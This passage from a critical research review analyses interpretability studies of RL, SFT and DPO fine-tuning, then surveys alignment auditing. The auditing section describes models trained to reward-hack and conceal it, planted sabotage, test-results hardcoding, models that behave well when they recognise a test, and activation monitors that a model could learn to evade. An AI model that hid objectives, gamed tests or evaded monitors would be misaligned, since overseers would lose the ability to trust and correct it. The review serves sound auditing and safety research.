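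They then trained one SAE on pooled activations from all 13 checkpoints. The SAE had 12,288 features, at most 32 of which could be active at once. With pooled activations, the SAE can learn a separate feature for a concept that appears only during training.

The drift of feature $f$ is the change in its average activation $\bar a_f$ between the first checkpoint and the last:

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

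Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. Most features barely moved, but about ten changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, next to the output. Another table in the paper lists one feature with a drift of 0.47, so the two tables evidently use different scales, and the ranking of features is more informative than the sizes of their drifts.

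The amplified features were active on arithmetic operators, the delimiters around formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of steps. The suppressed features were active on names and units from the problem and on connecting prose. The main features changed in the same direction when Du and colleagues switched the dataset or used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. Agreement across all features was only moderate, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 between algorithms.

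The choice of layer probably favours this result. Activations next to the output mostly determine the next token, so an SAE trained there tends to have features for kinds of token. The SAE also left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed many changes.

### What "around 80%" of the gain means

Du and colleagues tested whether the amplified features matter by adding the features' decoder vectors, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the starting model's activations at layer 27. They scored the responses on strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if it is in the required wrapper; lenient accuracy, which counts a correct answer anywhere; and tag rate, the share of responses with a wrapper.

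| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model, steered with α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Starting model, steered with α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| RL-tuned model | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain from reinforcement learning, but the paper doesn't show how this figure was calculated. By the numbers above, steering recovered 114% of the gain in strict accuracy. The published intervals imply that the test had 120 problems, of which the steered model solved 23 and the RL-tuned model 21, a difference too small to show that either model is better.

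Almost all of this gain comes from the model wrapping its answers in tags more often. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate, which gives 0.025 for the starting model and 0.164 for the RL-tuned one. Raising only the tag rate to the RL-tuned level would give 0.147, while raising only lenient accuracy would give 0.028. Steering therefore reproduces most of the increase in answers that a strict grader can find, but the headline 80% is not a share of an improvement in mathematics, because lenient accuracy rose by only four problems out of 120. The experiment is good evidence about formatting, since steering in random directions did not produce the same peak.

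Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In a separate test, they raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% that the RL-tuned model scored without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL-tuned model scored 61.4%. Prompting thus accounted for about a third of the gain on MATH-500, and the rest needs another explanation.

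### Reasoning gains and new features

Du and colleagues traced an early plateau in training to a decaying learning rate. When they continued from the plateau for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the tag rate rose from 0.108 to 0.983 and lenient accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408. They call the rise in accuracy a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. If the test again had 120 problems, the model solved 13 more, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The gain is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger test.

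They also looked for features involved in the arithmetic itself. Removing a small set of these from the RL-tuned model cut lenient accuracy on grade-school problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the untuned model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning.

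The arithmetic features stayed active throughout the RL-tuned model's solutions but faded during the untuned model's. Du and colleagues therefore suggest that the features reflect a computation the model has to sustain rather than a switch. The ablation alone shows only that the model's arithmetic depends on these features, and it might have depended on them just as much before training.

Whether reinforcement learning can create a new feature remains an open question. The paper's abstract describes a synthetic benchmark for testing this, with target features known in advance, but the paper reports no results from it. The closest evidence is behavioural and concerns the dispute over whether RL gives a model new abilities. RL corrected Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most probable answer on 29 grade-school problems, but the base model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts. Its average success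 rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, so these problems were not far beyond its ability.

### Supervised and reinforcement training from the same base

The Fixed-SAE experiment has no SFT control, so it can't show which changes are specific to reward. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an SFT model and an RL model from each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using 47,000 mathematics problems for one epoch. The RL runs used GRPO with a check on the final answer and no KL penalty. The SFT models were trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model.

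After training on mathematics alone, the RL version of Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 78.5% to 89.5% on SciQ, a set of science questions, while the SFT version fell to 51.8%. The two training runs used the same problems, but the SFT model learned from another model's text, at a learning rate 50 times higher. Shi and colleagues nevertheless attribute such differences solely to the training method. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that SFT causes much less forgetting when the model trains on text it wrote itself. Separating the effect of the reward from that of the text would therefore require a rejection-sampling control, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers.

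To compare all three models at once, Shi and colleagues extended the crosscoder to three decoders per feature and measured how much of a feature's total decoder norm belongs to each model $m$:

$$\text{MAS}_m = \frac{\lVert d^m \rVert_1}{\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d^{\text{SFT}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d^{\text{RL}} \rVert_1}$$

A feature that all three models share equally has a score of one third for each. Many features had high scores for the SFT model, but far fewer did for the RL model. The pattern was the same with crosscoders that compared each tuned model only with the base model, and in a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

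These crosscoders use the L1 penalty, which can make an old feature look new. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1.5 in the base model, 1.8 after RL and 4 after SFT. When each tuned model is compared with the base, its true share of their combined strength is 0.55 for RL and 0.73 for SFT. With $\lambda = 2$, as in the earlier shrinkage example, the penalty reduces every contribution by 1, so the measured shares are 0.62 and 0.86. If features above 0.8 count as specific to the tuned model, the concept is classified as specific to the SFT model, although the base model already had it.

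The penalty therefore makes the claim that SFT introduces many new features unreliable. It casts less doubt on the finding that SFT introduces more of them than RL, because it applied equally to both tuned models and exaggerated a difference that was already there. Meng and colleagues' token-level comparison also found that SFT changed many more predictions than RLVR did. But the size of the gap may depend on the text, because half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resembles the SFT model's training data more than it resembles anything the RL model wrote. Latent scaling would show how many of the SFT features are truly absent from the base model, but Shi and colleagues don't report this.

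### Features said to control generalisation

Shi and colleagues next looked for features that explain why training on mathematics helped with other subjects. For each of five question-answering benchmarks, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and found the features that were more active in the RL model at the last token. 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B appeared for all five benchmarks. The L1 problem matters less here because they selected features by activation, not by decoder norm.

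They then set these features to zero in the RL models and to a fixed high value in the base models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the selected questions. They did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, removed from RL model | Qwen3-4B, amplified in base | Qwen2.5-7B, removed from RL model | Qwen2.5-7B, amplified in base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
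| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

These numbers are hard to interpret because the questions were chosen so that the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. PIQA questions have two options, so the base model gets a question right whenever it changes its answer. With four options, switching to a random alternative would be right a third of the time. Most of the gains in the table are no larger than what could be produced by an intervention that only made the model switch answers at random.

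Shi and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen features, which would measure that effect. They also didn't test the intervention on questions the base model already answered correctly, so it might have introduced as many errors as it corrected. The experiment shows that the features influence which option the model chooses, but it's weak evidence that they give the model a general ability to apply what it learned in mathematics to other subjects.

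### One feature for tool use

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower skill of writing structured tool calls, which a program can read and execute. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained in this skill by reinforcement learning. They mainly used the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken, which reserves some features for each model. Shportko and colleagues trained 36 of these and 12 ordinary crosscoders with different settings, half on web text and half on tool-use examples. They counted a response as correct if it named one of the tools listed in the prompt.

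Replacing each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, without any steering, raised the RL model's accuracy from 19% to an average of 50.1%. All 48 crosscoders improved it, even though reconstruction discards information and would be expected to lower accuracy. The base model rose from 0% to 6.8% without any training, although it only named tools in prose and never wrote a call in the required format.

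Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder strips out noise from the RL model's activations and passes tool-related information to the base model through shared features. Alternatively, because half of its training examples involved tool use, the crosscoder may pull any activations towards those typical of tool use. Training a crosscoder on the same text with two copies of the base model would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, inserting the crosscoder changed behaviour by 31 percentage points, so it is not a neutral measuring instrument.

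The steering experiment used one crosscoder at layer 13 of the RL model. Multiplying the activation of one RL-only feature by 32 raised accuracy by 65.0 points (95% interval 47.9 to 82.1). Steering all seven available features did no better. With an ordinary crosscoder, steering one feature raised accuracy by 47.5 points, and steering 33 features raised it by 70.0.

The paper doesn't make clear what baseline the 65-point rise is measured from. It can't be the 57% that this crosscoder's reconstruction alone scored on a set of 100 prompts, because the total would exceed 100%. If the baseline was the untouched model's 19%, the steered model reached 84%. In that case, if the steered model also used the reconstruction, up to 38 of the 65 points could come from reconstruction. The result is also the best of many combinations of features and strengths, each tested on 40 prompts and not retested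 on new ones, so it probably overstates the effect.

In a published example, the prompt lists seven tools, and the RL model replies that the user's request is unclear and asks for details. With the feature amplified, the model invents a request to split a list of numbers into chunks and calls the matching tool. The scoring counts this as a success, although asking for details was arguably the better response. The feature is active on markers such as the tag that opens a tool call, so Shportko and colleagues describe the effect as a change in how readily the model writes tool calls. They don't claim that the base model lacked the ability to write them.

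### How DPO reduces toxic text

Earlier mechanistic work examined preference tuning at the level of neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, and each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how active it becomes, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream $x$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The function $g$ stays close to zero for negative inputs and passes large positive inputs almost unchanged.

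Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 medium, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. In the original model, they had found neurons whose value vectors promote insults and obscenities. DPO barely changed these vectors, but it made the neurons less active because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the neurons' key vectors.

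If $k_i \cdot x$ falls from 2 to 0.3, the neuron contributes little, but multiplying its key vector by 10 raises the product to 3. When Lee and colleagues did this to only seven neurons, the toxicity score returned to 0.458 with no loss of fluency, so DPO had bypassed the toxic components without removing them.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction these neurons explain. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 23.9% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity.

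Copying the shifts of every neuron that moved away from toxicity reduced toxic output more than DPO did in two models, and 85% and 94% as much as DPO did in Llama and Gemma. This success is partly due to the procedure itself, which leaves out every neuron that moved toward toxicity. The two studies are still compatible, because boosting a few toxic neurons can restore toxic text even if quieting those neurons was only a small part of how DPO suppressed it.

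*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses a preference-optimisation loss to train an adapter that steers SAE features. What the adapter learns is already expressed in features, so it does not have to be identified after training.

### Where the results conflict

In the RL studies, training mostly adjusted features the model already had, and the DPO studies found much the same for neurons. A feature is a direction in the residual stream, and thousands of neurons can each add a little to the same direction. The large effect of one feature on tool use is therefore consistent with the finding that DPO's effect involved about half of all neurons. The toxicity results fit this description. The shifts in individual neurons were small, yet subtracting a single toxicity direction from the activations also made the models much less toxic, though less so than DPO did.

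The findings conflict more seriously over what the changed features do. Du and colleagues found mostly formatting, and the tool-use feature also responds to formatting markers, whereas Shi and colleagues describe a general mechanism for transferring skills. Shi and colleagues' benchmark scores suggest that answer format may explain some of the transfer. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, about chance, and its RL version scored 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.6% to 76.1% after RL. A model that scores at chance may know the answers but fail to give them in the required format. Scoring the same interventions with both a strict and a lenient test would help settle this.

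The studies also differ on timing. In the Fixed-SAE run, 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 steps. Shi and colleagues report that the 50 features most specific to the RL model kept changing until late in training, while those most specific to the SFT model settled early. Their first checkpoint came after about 73 steps, by which time amplification in the Fixed-SAE run was nearly complete.

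The Fixed-SAE result is easier to trust here because it uses the same features throughout. Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. They warn elsewhere that feature numbers in separate crosscoders don't correspond, but they don't explain how they matched the features. Even with perfect matching, if nearly all the RL features have ratios close to 0.5, small errors would be enough to reshuffle the top 50.

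### What the experiments leave untested

None of the three RL studies used a reward model trained on human judgements, and the DPO studies covered only toxicity. So there is no comparable evidence on the features behind flattery or persuasive wrong answers, two of the main concerns about RLHF.

The evidence on layers is also limited. Shi and colleagues examined only the middle layer of each model. Du and colleagues measured drift at five depths but steered at layer 27, where formatting is easiest to find. They saw the same kinds of amplified features in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their ablations in those models were inconclusive.

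Reasoning is especially hard to separate from presentation in mathematics tasks with a required answer format, because the reward depends on both. One useful control would be to reward the format alone. Shao and colleagues did this but measured only accuracy. If a feature grew just as much in that run, its growth could not be attributed to the reward for correct answers.

The feature comparison should also include prompts from the training set, because a comparison on new problems alone could miss some changes. In one heavily trained run, Du and colleagues' model learned to answer its training prompts with a bare answer tag, and its average response to them shrank from 205 tokens to 9. It still wrote solutions of normal length on new problems.

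## Auditing a tuned model for objectives it does not state

In an alignment audit, an auditor searches a model for objectives or habits that its developers did not intend and that the model may not reveal when asked. Most measurements start from a specific question, such as whether a model became more accurate or refuses more often, but an auditor starts without one. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may have no such problems or the auditor may have missed them. To learn how far they can trust a clean result, researchers plant a known problem in a model and test whether auditors who don't know about it can find it.

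### The hidden-objective game

The best-known test of this kind is in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways its designers did not intend, and then trained it to keep this objective secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and people who know the objective cannot repeat the test.

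The same work introduced an attack called user persona sampling. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation. The auditor instead supplies the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say. If training taught the model to hide something only when writing as the assistant, the text it writes as the user may reveal it.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced the human teams with language-model agents to collect more attempts. These agents could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

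Pooling still requires someone to recognise the right report. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it 75% of the time, but the pool would contain about nine wrong reports on average.

The researchers describe the interpretability tools and the training-data search as key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it with a further test. Auditors outside a laboratory rarely have the training data, so most of them could not run the search. The 42% may also be too high, because Anthropic developed its agents on the same game that it used to test them.

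Another Anthropic agent searches for unknown problems by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Comparing auditing tools

One planted objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of hardcoding the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible.

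Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either SFT or KTO, a preference method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions made 56 models.

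An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. This is a generous standard, since a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without chat formatting, prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
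| User persona sampling, prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a response, prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, prompts from the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read the model's activations. Five other tools do, and whether they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had been trained on documents and then trained with SFT not to confess, but lowered it by about 3.5 points in models trained with KTO.

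One of the five was an activation oracle, a language model that Karvonen and colleagues trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded activations on 50 general prompts and queried the oracle five times about every token position. The oracle was among the strongest internal tools, improving on ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours. Its answers are generated text and can be wrong, so the agent had to test them by questioning the tuned model.

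In one group of models, the planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 14 of 16 with the oracle. The SAE's active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. Forced openings and raw-text continuation, which don't require access to activations, did slightly better than the oracle, at 15 of 16 each.

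An agent can also fail to use good evidence. For the models that hardcode test results, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These pointed almost directly at the behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. A low success rate therefore partly reflects the agent's ability, and a more capable agent might get more from the same tools.

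The success rates also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Raw-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had been trained on documents and given SFT to stop them confessing, probably because it prompts the model to reproduce the kind of document it learned from. For models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

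The models learned all 14 behaviours by imitation, not from reward. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit, so an objective that formed gradually over a long reinforcement learning run could be harder to find than any of these. However, the scoring can understate an agent's performance, because Llama already had quirks before the experiment and an agent received no credit for correctly reporting one.

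### Inferring the feedback from activations

Another way to look for an unintended objective is to estimate what the model treats as good and compare that with the feedback it received. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach with rewards that are known exactly. The paper uses "learned feedback patterns" to mean the changes in activations that RLHF produces and that help a model score well.

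In their first task, they used PPO to train three models of 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). A text earned one fifth of the sum of its words' ratings, within fixed limits, so a text with "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) would earn 1.2. They then looked for these ratings inside the tuned model:

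1. They trained SAEs on the five layers whose weights had changed most.
2. They made sets of three texts that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" or "awful".
3. They measured how far the activations for the positive word lay from those for the neutral word, and did the same for the negative word. They gave the second distance a minus sign.
4. They trained a linear probe to predict these signed distances from the SAE's output, and compared its predictions with the original word ratings.

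The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.04, 0.09 and 0.02 for the three models. Only the 0.09 was statistically significant, and it means the probe put about 55% of pairs in the right order. In one of the other models, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although the word's rating was 2.7.

The probes did far better on a coarser task. Marks and colleagues used DPO to train four models, the largest with 2 billion parameters, to prefer either helpful and harmless text or toxic text. A probe classified activations as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy.

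This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the models had absorbed the preferences, because Marks and colleagues supplied the signs themselves. For models trained towards toxicity, they swapped the labels because toxic text was now preferred. A probe that only distinguishes toxic from harmless text would reach the same accuracy with either set of labels. The base model's activations probably support that distinction too, but they report no probe trained on the base model for comparison.

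They also removed features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the film-review task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and did not change in the third. The features therefore contribute somewhat to positive writing in two of the models, but they might already have done so before RLHF.

A more convincing test would be to reward something people don't normally regard as good, such as the word "table". If a probe fitted in the same way before and after training showed "table" moving towards the positive words, the shift would be hard to explain by ordinary language. Rewarding pleasant words can't show whether the association came from the reward or from ordinary language, because the base model has already learned which words are pleasant.

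### Persona features as an early warning

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that it also appears after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so imitation isn't its only cause.

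The OpenAI researchers searched an SAE for features that could push the original model towards misalignment through steering, and named the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. Among pretraining documents, it activated most strongly on those that quoted morally questionable characters, and among jailbreak prompts, on those that told the model to play a different character. The researchers also read what the model wrote when they steered it with the feature.

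Several kinds of evidence support the name, but it is still a hypothesis about what the feature represents. The passages that activate a feature most strongly show it only at its extreme, and it might respond to something broader at ordinary levels. The steering result shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers, but doesn't establish that it caused them in any particular tuned model.

In some cases, the feature indicated misalignment before tests on sampled answers detected any, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* proposes using it as an early warning. This is plausible for rare behaviour. If one answer in 5,000 is malicious, a test of 1,000 answers will find none 82% of the time. If the feature becomes slightly more active on every answer, the same 1,000 answers could reveal the change. But a few early detections don't show how often the feature would give a false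 alarm, and an auditor would need to know that before acting on a rise in the feature when behavioural tests find no misalignment.

Watching this one feature could also miss part of the change. In follow-up work, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features that had become less active in the misaligned models. Increasing the activation of several of these features made the models behave well. Many of them caused little misbehavior when suppressed in the original model. A search for features that can cause misalignment would therefore overlook some of the features that can reverse it.

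### Detecting reward hacking from activations

Auditors can also look for signs of reward hacking while the model is writing. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that does this for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored.

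They trained SAEs on the last four layers and a classifier that predicts, from the SAE features at each token, which version of the model produced them. The monitor averages these predictions over the response and flags it if the average is above 0.5. They tested the monitor on new versions of the models, trained on mixtures that contained 5% to 90% hacking examples, and used GPT-4o's labels for each answer as the ground truth.

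The F1 score on these mixtures ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of hacks that the monitor catches and the share of its alarms that are right, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate. An F1 of 0.87 could mean that the monitor catches 87% of hacks and 87% of its alarms are right, or that it catches every hack but only 77% of its alarms are right.

The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that checks only the opening of a response might work for Llama but not for Qwen.

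The classifier learned to recognise a version of the model rather than an act of hacking. Narrow fine-tuning can shift activations even on unrelated text, so the monitor may partly be detecting the training data's style. It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning was involved, because Wilhelm and colleagues describe fine-tuning on example answers but name GRPO in an appendix without saying what the reward was. The hacking is therefore best treated as imitation of the example answers.

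Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, labelled individual attempts instead. They had Qwen3-8B write programs for competition problems, with up to three rounds of feedback from tests, and prompted it to pass the tests "by any means necessary". In some runs it could edit the tests, and in others they told it that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. They used GPT-5.4 to check the final files for shortcuts such as altered tests and hardcoded answers. Most of the dataset therefore shows hacking elicited by a prompt rather than learned in training.

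Jiang and colleagues found that a monitor should be trained to detect attempts at cheating, whether or not they succeed. If the labels mark only successful cheating, an attempt in which the model deletes one failing test but still fails another is labeled the same as honest work. Where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on such labels had an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting attempts. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the monitor tended to rate honest work as more suspicious than cheating. Training on labels that marked all attempts raised the range to 0.96–0.998.

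The best monitor that needed no extra pass through the language model combined activations with simple features of the final files. It had an AUROC of 0.997 when comparing attempts at the same problem, and it caught 99% of shortcuts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The files alone gave an AUROC of 0.985, and activations alone gave 0.987. Activations were also available before the model finished, and they already gave an AUROC of 0.949 when it had written three quarters of its last response.

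How useful a 1% false-alarm rate is depends on how common cheating is. These figures assume that the error rates stay the same:

| Share of attempts that cheat | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

About 20% of the test attempts contained a shortcut. When the tests were locked and the prompt did not encourage cheating, the rate was about 1%. At that lower rate, half the alarms would be false.

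In separate runs, Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to reward the model for passing the visible tests. On new problems, the model cheated in 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed. The prompt had encouraged shortcuts from the start, so these figures don't show how much the reward added. Another run penalised the model when a text-based detector flagged it. In that run, an activation monitor that played no part in training flagged 96% of the shortcuts. This is the most direct evidence here that an activation monitor can recognise hacking during reinforcement learning, though it covers only one 8-billion-parameter model. If developers use a probe as a training signal, it can stop being informative, because the model may learn to change what the probe detects without changing its behaviour.

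### Audits before release

Laboratories have begun to use internal comparisons on models they release. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) used model diffing to track how behaviours that depend on awareness of being tested emerged during training.

Behavioural tests alone are poorly suited to this problem because a model may recognise them and behave differently. If a model would misbehave in 10% of ordinary situations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured misbehaviour rate will be 2%. If training then teaches it to recognise every test, the measured rate falls to zero, although the model behaves no better for users. Comparing internal features between checkpoints could show that the model got better at recognising tests as its scores improved. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing might have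 caught the overly sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before release, but they don't test this.

Much of an audit still consists of reading transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how well a light version of Anthropic's audit works. They used SFT on a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make three models that sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to hide the sabotage. Two harmless models served as controls.

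An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time with coin flips. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each control.

The agent's summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but combining them hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.07. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

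The choice of comparison model also mattered. Both harmless models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish from them. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released model.

This was a fairly easy test of the audit, because the saboteurs sometimes stated their goal in their reasoning and also sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. The result is good evidence that the audit can catch a model that makes no effort to hide, but not that it can catch one that recognises the audit and behaves well until it is over.

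The audit also missed one clue. When later prompted to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", one of the saboteurs wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Again, asking a model to write as something other than the assistant revealed what it had learned.

Few of these results have been checked independently. Anthropic staff designed the sabotage test, trained the models and carried out the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and agent, so outsiders can repeat that work. Anthropic and OpenAI did a rarer kind of check, in which each ran its own alignment evaluations on the other's public models to look at their propensity for harmful actions, and both published the findings. Outsiders can't repeat the feature comparison in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, because it needs checkpoints that Anthropic doesn't publish.
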